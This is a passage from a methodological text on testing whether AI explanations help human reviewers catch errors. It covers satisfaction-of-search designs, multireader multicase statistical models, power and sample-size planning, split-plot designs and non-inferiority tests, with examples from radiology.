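Readers also see 12 rationales with no planted fault, mixed in at random. These measure false alarms and correct the imbalance in Hollingworth's mix of scenes. A subtle fault appears in 12 of the 24 rationales with an obvious fault and in 12 of the 24 without one. Finding an obvious fault therefore doesn't change the chance that the rationale also has a subtle one, so readers no longer have a good reason to stop early.

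The software should record where and when the reader makes each mark, how confident they are, and when they finish. It should time the reporting separately so that researchers can subtract it. Researchers can also use eye tracking, or reveal one paragraph at a time, to learn whether the reader reached the second fault at all. Wolfe describes a common way of classifying misses by gaze, in which the reader either never looked at the target, glanced at it for less than about half a second, or studied it and decided not to report it. Only the first kind clearly suggests an incomplete search.

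The main result is the share of subtle faults that a reader finds when the subtle fault is the only fault in the rationale, minus the share found when an obvious fault is also present. This comparison should include every rationale with a subtle fault, whichever fault the reader found first. Becker and colleagues recommend starting with this comparison and using the corrected conditional figure only if the comparison shows at least some sign of a loss.

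Researchers can also compare false alarms to check whether readers have become more cautious. Rationales with only fault A are the baseline for those with both faults, and clean rationales are the baseline for those with only fault B. If readers report fewer subtle faults when an obvious one is present but also give fewer false alarms, they may have raised their standard for reporting, as the radiologists in Berbaum's 2015 study did.

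The correction is particularly important when researchers compare two kinds of explanation. Suppose readers find half of the subtle faults with either kind, whether or not an obvious fault is present. When they find both faults, they find the obvious one first 95% of the time with plain text, but only 70% of the time with highlighted text, because the highlights sometimes draw them to the subtle fault first. The uncorrected conditional comparison would show a loss of about 1 percentage point for plain text and 9 for highlighted text. Researchers might then reject the highlights, even though they don't make readers miss more subtle faults.

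If the highlights can miss faults, the study should also separate the effect of a missing highlight from that of a first finding. These invented results show how:

| | Subtle faults found without highlights | Subtle faults found when highlights miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle fault alone | 60% | 45% |
| Beside an obvious fault, which any highlights mark | 50% | 30% |

The missing highlight alone causes a drop of 15 points, and the obvious fault alone causes a drop of 10. Together they cause a drop of 30, which is 5 more than the sum, so each makes the other's effect somewhat worse. Comparing only the 60% with the 30% would not be enough to separate the two effects.

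Small changes to the design would test the three accounts. If people stop too early, those who continue longer after the first fault should miss fewer second faults. If they look only for more faults like the first, they should miss fewer second faults of that kind than of other kinds, for example when both faults are wrong amounts. If the first fault occupies their memory, hiding the sentence once they have marked it should help them find the second. Hiding marked sentences would also be an easy way to improve a real checking tool.

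### Accepting the first good reason

A reader may also stop checking an explanation once one reason seems enough to justify the output. Suppose a model refuses a loan, and the explanation gives the applicant's large debts and then their postcode. A reader who thinks the debts justify the refusal may not consider whether the postcode should count. Strictly, this isn't satisfaction of search, because the first reason isn't a fault. A matched triplet can still test for it, with one version giving only the debts, another only the postcode, and the third both.

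Researchers should ask readers to mark every reason that the lender's rules forbid. If they ask only whether the refusal was fair, a reader could notice the postcode and still reasonably answer that the debts justified it. Researchers could also reverse the order of the reasons in half of the cases to test whether the order matters. If readers mark the postcode less often when the debts come first, they have probably stopped checking.

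### Why the effect might not carry over

People can search an image in any order, but they usually read text from beginning to end. A reader of a short rationale will probably reach the second fault whether or not they noticed the first, so early stopping is less likely. The order of the faults also matters more in text than in an image, so the obvious fault should come first in half of the claims and second in the other half. A saliency map, like an X-ray, can be searched in any order, so the effect may carry over to maps more readily than to text.

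A first fault could even help readers find others. Someone who sees that a rationale cites an irrelevant clause may distrust the rest and check it more carefully. By contrast, an added nodule gives a radiologist no reason to distrust the X-ray. The study should therefore test whether a first fault improves detection of the others, as well as whether it reduces it.

Explanations also have no fixed set of targets. Hollingworth's participants knew they were looking for at most two faces, and a face was either there or not. Readers of a rationale may object to a vague phrase or a missing reason that the researchers hadn't considered a fault, and independent judges would have to decide which objections are valid. A reader who has marked one serious fault may also see no point in listing smaller ones. The instructions should ask for every fault, and some practice cases should contain two, so that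 an unmarked fault is more likely to be one the reader didn't notice.

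## Statistical analysis when both readers and cases vary

If 60 people each judged 48 rationales in the study of insurance claims, they would give 2,880 responses. These responses would come from only 60 people and 48 claims, and they would be correlated, because a careless reader makes mistakes on many rationales and many readers miss a well-hidden fault. An analysis that treats every response as independent can make the result look far more certain than it is.

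A subtler mistake is to account for variation between readers but not between cases. Researchers do this when they average each reader's scores under each condition and compare the averages with a t-test. The result then applies only to new readers judging the same cases, but researchers usually want to know whether an explanation will help with outputs the model hasn't produced yet.

### Three sources of uncertainty

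Suppose *r* readers each judge *c* cases under both of two conditions. The variance of the measured difference between the conditions is

2 × [*V*(condition × reader)/*r* + *V*(condition × case)/*c* + *V*(residual)/(*rc*)].

*V*(condition × reader) measures how much the effect of the explanation varies between readers, and *V*(condition × case) how much it varies between cases. *V*(residual) covers everything else, including readers' inconsistency. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result.

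Readers' general skill and the general difficulty of the cases don't appear in the formula. A hard case is hard under both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

The formula is rearranged from one in Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their two interaction variances are half as large as the ones here. Anyone who takes these variances from software with that coding should double them before using the formula.

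For example, if the three variances are 0.002, 0.02 and 0.15, with accuracy measured from 0 to 1, the effect of the explanation has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points across readers and 20 points across cases.

| | 200 readers, 10 cases | 20 readers, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per condition | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Condition × reader term | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Condition × case term | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
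| Residual term | 0.000075 | 0.000075 |
| Standard error | 0.065 | 0.027 |
| Standard error if case variation is ignored | 0.013 | 0.019 |

The two studies collect the same number of responses, but the one with more cases is much more precise. Ignoring case variation makes the ten-case study look more precise instead. With 200 readers and 10 cases, a researcher who made this mistake would find a statistically significant difference about 69% of the time, instead of the intended 5%, even if the explanation had no effect on average. Recruiting more readers would not help much, because even an unlimited number of them, with the same 10 cases, would reduce the true standard error only to 0.063.

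Explanation studies often have many people and few cases, like the one in which 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays.

### The same mistake with words and faces

Psychologists identified this problem decades ago. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark made famous in 1973. One researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on a language task, and finds significantly higher scores for nouns. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds the opposite. Each result may be right for the words tested, but neither is good evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

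Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The researchers had treated a random sample of words as a fixed effect, as if those were the only words they cared about. *Can We Count on LLMs?* applies the argument to claims about what the language model GPT-4 can do, since the choice of test questions can matter as much as the choice of words.

Many psychologists kept making the mistake, partly because the standard analysis of variance (ANOVA) made it hard to treat both people and items as random. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny recommended mixed models, which estimate variation across people and across items at the same time.

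In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) checked 100 brain-imaging experiments and found that 63 should have allowed for variation between stimuli, such as the faces or words shown to participants. They knew of no earlier brain-imaging experiment that had treated both participants and stimuli as random. When they reanalysed real data, they found that the standard method inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most data sets.

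Their simulations also show why large samples of people can worsen the error from ignoring variation between stimuli. When that variation was moderate, the correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

Evaluations of AI systems can have the opposite problem, with many items and few raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) reanalysed the scores that three annotators gave eight systems for generating emotional content in several languages. A conventional test, allowing only for variation between items, found a significant difference in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. A test that treated the annotators as a sample of possible annotators found none. Three annotators are too few to show that the systems were equally good, but all three agreed on which system was better in only 5 pairs.

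### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The variance formula suits scores such as accuracy, where each response is right or wrong. The AUC is different because it compares positive cases with negative ones, so a single response has no AUC. Obuchowski and Rockette solved this problem in 1995 by analysing one AUC for each reader under each condition. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the model for reader *j* under condition *i*:

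AUC*ᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *τᵢ* + *Rⱼ* + (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | The overall average AUC |
| *τᵢ* | The effect of the condition, which is fixed |
| *Rⱼ* | How far the reader's general skill is from the average |
| (*τR*)*ᵢⱼ* | How much more or less this reader benefits from the condition than others do |
| *εᵢⱼ* | Error from the particular choice of cases and from the reader's inconsistency |

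An ordinary ANOVA assumes that the errors are independent. Here they are not, because all the readers judge the same cases. If the sample happens to include several unusually obvious tumours, everyone's AUC will be too high together. The model therefore has three covariances, which measure how strongly the errors move together:

- Cov1 is for the same reader under different conditions.
- Cov2 is for different readers under the same condition.
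- Cov3 is for different readers under different conditions.

Cases that are easy for everyone under both conditions raise Cov2 and Cov3 equally and don't bias the comparison, whereas cases that are easy under only one condition raise Cov2 but not Cov3. Cov2 − Cov3 therefore measures how much the choice of cases could favour one condition by chance.

To test whether the conditions differ, researchers calculate

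*F* = MS(*T*) / [MS(*T*×*R*) + *r* × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)].

With two conditions, MS(*T*) is *r*/2 times the squared difference between their average AUCs. MS(*T*×*R*) is half the variance of the individual readers' differences in AUC. A large *F* means that the conditions differ by more than variation between readers and cases would normally produce. Without the covariance term, the test is a paired t-test on the readers' AUCs, which treats the cases as fixed.

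The same paper illustrates the method with data from Carolyn Van Dyke. Five radiologists looked for a tear in the wall of the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan from 114 patients, 45 of whom had a tear. The average AUC was 0.941 with one kind and 0.897 with the other, and the *p*-value for the difference was 0.052.

The published figures imply that MS(*T*) was about 0.0048, MS(*T*×*R*) about 0.00055 and the covariance term about 0.00052, so *F* was about 4.5. A paired t-test would have left out the covariance term, raising *F* to about 8.7 and lowering the *p*-value to about 0.04.

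That is a small change, but the formula multiplies Cov2 − Cov3 by the number of readers. If 200 similar radiologists had read the same scans, the covariance term would have been nearly 40 times as large as MS(*T*×*R*), and a t-test would have given a standard error about six times too small. This mistake hardly matters with five radiologists but can ruin an explanation study with hundreds of participants.

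### The jackknife and Gallas's method

One way to estimate the covariances is the jackknife, in which researchers leave out one case at a time and recalculate the AUC. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz built an entire analysis on this idea. They gave each case a pseudovalue, which shows how much it contributes to a reader's AUC:

pseudovalue = *c* × (AUC with all cases) − (*c* − 1) × (AUC without this case).

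In the earlier example with eight written answers, the reader's AUC was 0.875. Leaving out the false answer that the reader rated 2 raises the AUC to 0.958, so this answer's pseudovalue is 8 × 0.875 − 7 × 0.958, or about 0.29. Leaving out the false answer rated 5 lowers the AUC to 0.833, which gives a pseudovalue of about 1.17. Answers that the reader judged well therefore get high pseudovalues, and the average of all eight is 0.875, the same as the reader's AUC.

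Researchers then analyse the pseudovalues with a mixed-effects ANOVA in which readers and cases are both random. *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* recommends a modified version of the original method. In a fully crossed study, this version gives the same result as the Obuchowski-Rockette method with jackknife covariances. The Obuchowski-Rockette method is more general because it also covers split-plot designs and allows other ways of estimating the covariances.

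Brandon Gallas, who led the prevalence experiments described earlier, developed a nonparametric method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the ROC curve or the distribution of ratings. It starts from comparisons between pairs of cases, like the 16 in the example, and estimates how the variance of the AUC depends on the numbers of readers, positive cases and negative cases. The University of Arizona's *OneShot MRMC* is a free program for this calculation, and *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* used the FDA's iMRMC software for it.

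The method can fail when the two conditions are very similar. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, explains that the method uses the same test statistic as Obuchowski-Rockette but without the limits on the covariances. In simulations with identical or nearly identical tests, the estimated variance was sometimes negative. A true variance cannot be negative, so such an estimate gives no usable confidence interval. An explanation and a convincing placebo might be similar enough to cause this problem, so Obuchowski-Rockette is the safer choice for comparing them.

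Statisticians have also compared five methods by reanalysing data from three published studies. When they treated readers as random, Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz, Obuchowski-Rockette and a method by Beiden, Wagner and Campbell led to roughly the same conclusions, though the last tended to give wider intervals. A hierarchical method by Ishwaran sometimes found significant differences that the others did not. Results also depended on whether the AUC came from a smoothed curve and whether readers were treated as random or fixed. Researchers should therefore make both choices before they see the data.

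### Yes-or-no answers

For yes-or-no answers, researchers can use mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the odds that a response is correct:

log odds = *a* + *b* × condition + reader + case + condition × (reader's extra benefit + case's extra benefit).

Here *b* is the average effect of the explanation. The "reader" and "case" terms are random intercepts, which allow for differences in reader skill and case difficulty. The two "extra benefit" terms are random slopes, which let the explanation's effect vary by reader and by case.

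Researchers often include the intercepts but omit the slopes. In a fully crossed study, the intercepts alone help little, because readers' general skill and cases' general difficulty cancel out when the conditions are compared. The slopes correspond to the condition × reader and condition × case terms in the variance formula, which make the comparison uncertain.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) shows how much an effect can vary between people. In the experiment, 128 people rated how well they understood visual explanations of AI models, with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised ratings by 0.35 points on average. The planned analysis assumed the same effect for everyone, so the researchers also fitted a model with a random slope for each person. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.49 across people. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, the commentary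 lowered the ratings given by about a quarter of the people. Those who gave low ratings without the commentary gained the most from it.

Random slopes are hard to estimate with only a few readers, and the software may fail to find a solution. For a fully crossed study with five or six readers, researchers can instead apply the Obuchowski-Rockette method to each reader's sensitivity and specificity.

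| Type of data | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| Confidence ratings, fully crossed | Obuchowski-Rockette or Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz |
| Confidence ratings, split-plot | Obuchowski-Rockette |
| Confidence ratings, clearly different conditions, no assumed curve | Gallas's method |
| Yes-or-no answers, few readers, fully crossed | Obuchowski-Rockette on sensitivity and specificity |
| Yes-or-no answers, many readers or different cases for each reader | Mixed-effects logistic regression with random slopes |

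A study can use more than one method of analysis. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* collected both a confidence score and a yes-or-no decision for every case. It analysed the AUC with the Obuchowski-Rockette method, and sensitivity and specificity with mixed models.

Sometimes it is reasonable to treat cases as fixed. If a company sends only 12 standard letters and wants to know whether an explanation helps staff check them, those 12 letters are all the cases that matter. Readers can also be treated as fixed. Lukassen and colleagues treated the electricity forecasts as random but their two language-model judges as fixed, so their results apply to new forecasts judged by the same two models.

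### When readers judge different cases

A fully crossed study can be too much work for each reader. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a partly crossed design instead. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat doctors tried to identify the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic medical information. Each doctor judged 25 patients, drawn at random from a set of 195. One to two weeks later, the doctors reviewed the same cases again with their first answers and an AI's suggestions and rationales, and could change their answers.

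The doctors judged 192 patients in total, with a median of four doctors per patient. Spreading the work over more patients made the study more precise. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error would be about 0.027 for this design, compared with about 0.046 if all 32 doctors had judged the same 25 patients. But this design also requires a reference standard for 192 patients instead of 25.

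Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% over the 800 pairs of answers. Doctors corrected 99 wrong answers but changed 43 right answers to wrong ones. If the 800 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 4 to 10 percentage points. Hou and colleagues instead used bootstrapping, drawing readers and patients at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gain each time. Their interval was 1.7 to 13.5 points, about twice as wide.

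Their main analysis was a mixed-effects logistic regression with random intercepts for doctors and patients. It gave a *p*-value below 0.001, which suggests more certainty than the bootstrap interval does. The model assumed that the AI had the same effect for every patient, but accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The researchers also tried models that let the effect vary between doctors, but these changes in accuracy suggest that variation between patients was the bigger concern. But bootstrapping both readers and cases tends to overstate the uncertainty, because it counts some of the residual noise more than once. The right interval is probably wider than the regression implies and narrower than the bootstrap interval.

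The study also shows why odds ratios can be hard to compare. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.33, the main model gives 1.49, and a model with an extra random intercept for each doctor-patient pair gives 1.92. All three describe the same 7-point gain. A model that accounts for more of the variation usually gives a larger odds ratio, so researchers should report the percentages as well.

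For cancers and precancerous growths, sensitivity rose from 53.9% to 75.0%. The 128 pairs of answers behind this result came from only 34 patients, and the interval for the gain runs from 4.3 to 42.0 points. Every doctor saw the AI's suggestion in the second round, so no analysis can fully separate the AI's effect from the benefit of a second look.

### How radiologists report their analyses

Radiology has good statistical methods, but papers often don't report enough to show whether researchers used them properly. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup et al.) reviewed 51 studies from 2010 to 2012. The review found them by searching for papers that cited key work on MRMC analysis, so most of the researchers who ran the studies probably knew the recommended methods.

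All 51 studies set out to analyse the AUC, but 21 did not show an ROC curve, and 26 of the other 30 showed only a smoothed curve without the data points behind it. This matters because readers often give the lowest possible rating to most negative cases. All the data points then lie near the left side of the graph, and software fills in the rest of the curve by assumption, so part of the AUC may come from a region with no data.

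Only three of the 51 studies described how readers' ratings were distributed over the scale. None of the three had the bell-shaped distribution that common curve-fitting software assumes, yet 17 studies reported that their data met the necessary assumptions. Only six reported training readers to use the rating scale. When the AUC did not change significantly, researchers tended to blame a small sample instead of considering that the new test might not help.

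The review also warns against treating several observations from one patient as independent. The equivalent mistake in an explanation study would be to treat ten answers from one conversation as ten independent cases. A misreading of the user's first question could make all ten answers wrong.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* adds that papers often fail to state whether their conclusions apply to new readers, new cases or both. They also rarely publish their variance estimates, which other researchers need to plan new studies. An explanation study should state which of these its conclusions apply to, report its variance estimates, and publish every reader's ratings where consent allows.

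### How explanation studies treat their cases

No survey appears to have counted how many explanation studies treat cases as random. Rong and colleagues found that researchers usually use ANOVA, t-tests or rank-based tests. Researchers normally apply these to each participant's scores, which leaves out variation between cases. *Position*, which calls for better user studies of explanations, analysed 607 papers and found that most lacked a baseline or placebo comparison, but its main findings do not cover random effects.

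Six user studies published since 2023 give a rough idea of current practice. They come from a search that favoured papers using mixed models, so they probably make the field look better than it is.

Only two of the six treated cases as random. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations of clinical advice, included random intercepts for both image and participant, which significantly improved the model's fit. *Less or More* (2025), which tested short explanations on very small screens, treated participants and trials as random when analysing response times and how often people accepted the AI's recommendation. For ratings such as trust and satisfaction, it treated only participants as random.

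The other four did not treat cases as random. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* treated its scenarios as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those scenarios. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) and *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) included random effects only for participants. *For Better or Worse* (2023) used mixed models because each participant gave several measurements, but mentions no effect for cases.

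This sample is too small to estimate a percentage, but it shows that researchers can use a mixed model without allowing for variation between cases. Their conclusions may still go beyond their data. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found papers that drew conclusions about people far beyond the groups they had studied. A claim that an explanation method works in general also covers every output it might explain, so a study with eight fixed cases can't support it, however many people take part.

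## Numbers of readers and cases

Before a study begins, researchers must decide how many readers and cases it needs. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is as large as the one they want to detect.

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* works through an example using the MRI study of aortic tears, with its five radiologists and 114 patients, as a pilot. Suppose researchers now want to detect an AUC difference of 0.05 between the two kinds of scan in a fully crossed study. These combinations give 80% power:

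| Radiologists | Cases | Total readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 213 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 2,144 |
| 20 | about 95 | about 3,800 |
| 100 | about 79 | about 15,800 |

The first four rows use the paper's figures, and the last two apply its formula to larger groups. Adding a sixth radiologist reduces the number of cases needed by 43, but going from 20 radiologists to 100 reduces it by only about 16. If a tear happens to show up unusually well on one kind of scan, that kind has an advantage with every radiologist, and averaging over more of them doesn't remove it. With fewer than about 75 cases, no number of radiologists would give 80% power.

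Adding cases also helps only up to a limit, because some radiologists read one kind of scan better than the other, and more cases only make the estimates of those individual differences more precise. Three radiologists are not enough even with 2,000 cases, and by the same formula a study with three radiologists and unlimited cases would have only about 62% power. Three people also give a poor estimate of how much radiologists vary, so the average difference would have to exceed about four standard errors to be significant, compared with about two in a large study.

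These figures are for the pilot's mix of patients, so 213 cases means 84 with a tear and 129 without. Researchers who plan a different mix need to recalculate, which is easier with Gallas's method.

### What the shortcuts give up

Researchers can reduce the numbers by treating readers or cases as fixed.

| Analysis | Results apply to | Cases needed with 5 readers | Power with 7 readers and 148 cases |
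|---|---|---|---|
| Both random | New readers and new cases | 213 | 80.2% |
| Readers fixed | These readers and new cases | 126 | 89.9% |
| Cases fixed | New readers and these cases | 166 | 94.5% |

Both shortcuts reduce the number of cases needed by narrowing the question. With readers fixed, a hospital could learn which kind of scan suits its own five radiologists, but not which suits radiologists in general. With cases fixed, the result would apply to other radiologists, but only when they read the scans of the same 166 patients.

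An analysis with fixed cases still needs 166 of them because readers are inconsistent, and a larger set averages out more of their inconsistency. The true requirement is probably lower, because the program uses an upper limit for the inconsistency. It can't measure the actual amount because nobody in the pilot read the same scan twice.

The paper recommends at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, it advises treating the readers as fixed, which limits the conclusions to those readers. This would be reasonable for a company choosing an explanation for its three auditors, but not for a researcher who wants to recommend an explanation method to others.

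### Sparing the readers

Sometimes each reader can use only one condition, for example because they can't unlearn what an explanation has taught them. The study then needs more readings, because differences in general skill between readers no longer cancel out of the comparison. In the aortic example, eight radiologists who read both kinds of scan would do 2,144 readings in total. With a separate group of ten for each kind of scan, each radiologist would read 135 cases, for a total of 2,700. Each person would do about half as much reading, but the study would need 20 people instead of eight.

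If readers can use both conditions, a mixed split-plot design saves more work. Researchers divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases, under both conditions. Suppose the eight radiologists form two groups of four, and each group reads a different set of 87 cases. By the formula, this gives about the same standard error as having all eight read the same 134 cases. Total readings fall from 2,144 to 1,392, but the study needs a reference standard for 174 patients instead of 134.

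Readings of the same case are correlated, so a tenth opinion on one case adds less information than a first opinion on another. Gallas (2022) explains in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* that split-plot designs avoid these diminishing returns. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018) proved in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* that the design can match the power of a fully crossed study with fewer readings, but it needs more cases with a confirmed diagnosis. In an example from *Reducing the number of reader interpretations in MRMC studies* (2009), 20 readers each judge 132 cases instead of 200, but researchers must confirm the diagnosis in 64 more cases.

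The saving from splitting depends on how much the choice of cases can favour one condition, and is zero if it can't favour either. The effect of explanations probably varies a lot from case to case, since they may help with some outputs and mislead on others, as the AI's suggestions did in the hoarseness study by Hou and colleagues.

Each of the five mammogram experiments on prevalence used this design, with four groups of five radiologists. For one experiment, Gallas gives a standard error of 0.023 for the AUC, compared with 0.041 for a fully crossed version with more than twice as many readings. The size of this advantage is doubtful because the figures for the fully crossed version are inconsistent. Twenty readers with 30 cancers each would make 600 readings of cancers, not the 2,540 listed. The design also helped with recruitment, because radiologists could join several experiments and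 read different cases in each. As a result, 42 radiologists filled the 100 places for readers.

If the cases are split too much, researchers can't estimate how well each reader performs or how much readers vary. As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests that each reader should judge at least 20 positive and 20 negative cases, and that at least three readers should judge each case.

### How explanation studies choose their size

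Researchers who test explanations usually plan the number of people but pay less attention to the number of cases. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026), a study of a chatbot that tells people what an explanation can't show, is an example.

Participants saw an AI's scores for people applying for a higher credit card limit, with one of two kinds of explanation. Feature importance showed how much each fact about the applicant raised or lowered the score. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how the score would change if one fact changed. One group had only the explanation. A second group had a chatbot that pointed out when their question went beyond the explanation, and a third had a version that also showed another explanation with the answer.

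After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". These are the shares of those six that people got right:

| | Feature importance | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

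People also did better with the full chatbot on the four questions the explanation could answer, so their improvement did not come only from being more willing to say they couldn't tell.

Xuan and colleagues chose their sample size with G*Power, a program for power calculations. They assumed an effect that is "medium" by a common convention. For three groups with evenly spaced averages, this means the highest and lowest averages are about 0.6 standard deviations apart. The calculation gave 53 people in each of six groups, or 318 in total. They recruited 320 and analysed the answers of 316. Groups of about this size are common, and those in the experiment on wavy lines were similar.

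The power calculation treated people as the only source of random variation, so its 80% power applies to repeating the study with new people but the same questions about the same two applicants. The later analysis included a random intercept for each question but no random slopes, so it assumed that the chatbot helped equally with every question of the same type.

Suppose the chatbot's benefit has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions. With six questions, the standard error would be at least 8 points however many people took part, and the 95% confidence interval would extend at least 16 points either way. The full chatbot's gains of 37 and 44 points over the explanation alone would still be clearly above zero, but its 16-point advantage over the simpler chatbot for feature importance would not. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the six questions are three questions,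 each asked about two applicants.

*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* explains that conventional power calculations don't count the test items as a source of variation, so they can't show how many items a study needs. Repeating an experiment with more people and the same items doesn't solve this problem. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that replications should use new items, and often more of them.

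Xuan and colleagues could easily have used more cases. They could have drawn 60 applicants and shown each participant two at random, without giving participants any extra work. A radiologist who wants 60 more cases needs 60 more confirmed diagnoses, but in the chatbot study a computer generates the explanations, and the researchers can work out the right answers from the explanations and the model. Explanation studies of this kind are therefore well suited to split-plot designs.

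Splitting readers into groups, each with its own cases, can greatly reduce the number of readings. With the variances assumed in the previous section (0.002, 0.02 and 0.15), a fully crossed study with 60 readers needs each reader to judge about 179 cases under both conditions to have 80% power to detect a 5-point gain in accuracy. With six groups of ten, each reader judges only about 47 cases under both conditions. The total number of cases rises to 282, but the number of readings falls from about 21,500 to 5,600.

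Radiologists don't always plan these numbers well either. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* justifies its 500 cases by how precisely they measure a single radiologist's AUC, and its 17 readers by citing the advice to use at least four. Neither justification shows how likely the study was to detect a benefit from the AI.

### Getting the variances from a pilot

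A pilot should be a small version of the main study, with similar readers and cases and the same conditions. A fully crossed pilot is convenient because researchers can also use its estimates to plan the other designs. Free software calculates the variances and covariances of the Obuchowski-Rockette model for AUCs. For yes-or-no answers, researchers can estimate the three terms of the variance formula.

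Researchers adjust some of these estimates for the planned number of cases. If the main study will have twice as many cases as the pilot, they halve the error variance and the covariances. They don't change the condition × reader variance, because more cases don't make readers more alike.

Variance estimates from a small pilot are rough. With five readers, the 95% confidence interval for a variance between readers runs from about a third to eight times the estimate. If the condition × reader variance in the aortic example were twice the estimate, the plan with five readers and 213 cases would have about 66% power instead of 80%. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation with larger variances and choose numbers of readers and cases that still give reasonable power.

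Variances from another task can also give the wrong number of cases. *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism*, a study of scans for an overactive parathyroid gland, used its researchers' own earlier pilot to calculate that nine readers would need only 30 cases per round. The aortic example would need about 125 cases with the same number of readers.

Without a pilot, researchers can base a first budget on a guess about how much readers differ. If they think an aid changes the AUC of the middle 95% of readers by between −0.02 and +0.08, they can divide the width of that range, 0.10, by 3.92 to get the standard deviation. Half of its square, about 0.00033, is the condition × reader variance.

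According to *Re-use of pilot data and interim analysis of pivotal data* (2017), some researchers include their pilot data in the main study because cases and readers are hard to find. This can produce too many false positives if they check whether the aid seems to work before deciding how to continue and don't correct the analysis for it. In an explanation study, carryover from the pilot is another reason to use new readers for the main study.

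### The smallest difference worth detecting

A pilot is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In the aortic study, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC ran from just below zero to 0.088. Researchers should instead start with the smallest difference that would matter in practice, calculate how many readers and cases they need to detect it, and check whether they can obtain that many.

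Suppose a company's staff check 10,000 model answers a month, of which 500 are wrong, and reading an explanation adds 20 seconds per answer, or about 56 hours a month. If explanations raise the share of errors that staff catch by 2 percentage points, they catch ten more errors a month, which may not justify the time. With a 10-point gain, they would catch 50 more. If the company considers 50 more errors the least that would justify 56 hours, the study should be able to detect a 10-point gain.

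Detecting a smaller difference takes many more cases. In the aortic example, a study with eight radiologists would need roughly 650 cases instead of 134 to detect a difference of 0.03. With five radiologists and 213 cases, it would have only about a 39% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. A non-significant result would then be weak evidence about whether the difference is large enough to matter, especially if the researchers set the threshold at 0.05 only because they lacked the resources to detect a smaller difference. Reporting the confidence interval helps because it shows which differences the data can't rule out.

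### Showing that an explanation is no worse

Sometimes a new explanation only has to be about as good as the old one, for example because it is shorter or cheaper to produce. Researchers then need a non-inferiority test to determine whether the new explanation is worse by less than a margin they chose in advance.

Suppose the margin is 3 percentage points of accuracy. If the 95% confidence interval for accuracy with the new explanation minus accuracy with the old one runs from −2 to +4, the new explanation passes because the whole interval is above −3. It fails if the interval runs from −5 to +6, even though the two explanations don't differ significantly. Small studies often find no significant difference, so treating that result as proof of equality would reward researchers for recruiting too few readers or cases.

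Non-inferiority studies are not necessarily smaller. In the aortic example, a study with a margin of 0.03 needs the same numbers of readers and cases as the original plan if the new scan is truly better by 0.02, because the margin and the true difference add up to 0.05. If the scans are equally good, the sum is only 0.03, and eight radiologists would again need roughly 650 cases.

A new explanation can also pass the non-inferiority test easily if neither it nor the old explanation helps readers. The study should therefore include readers who see only the model's output, to confirm that the old explanation improves decisions. Non-inferiority to a placebo is worthless for the same reason, so a new explanation should have to outperform a placebo.

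Researchers can combine the two kinds of test. They might require an explanation to increase the share of wrong outputs that readers reject without reducing the share of correct outputs they accept by more than 2 percentage points. The study then needs enough wrong outputs for the first test and enough correct ones for the second.

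## Whether automated ratings can replace human readers

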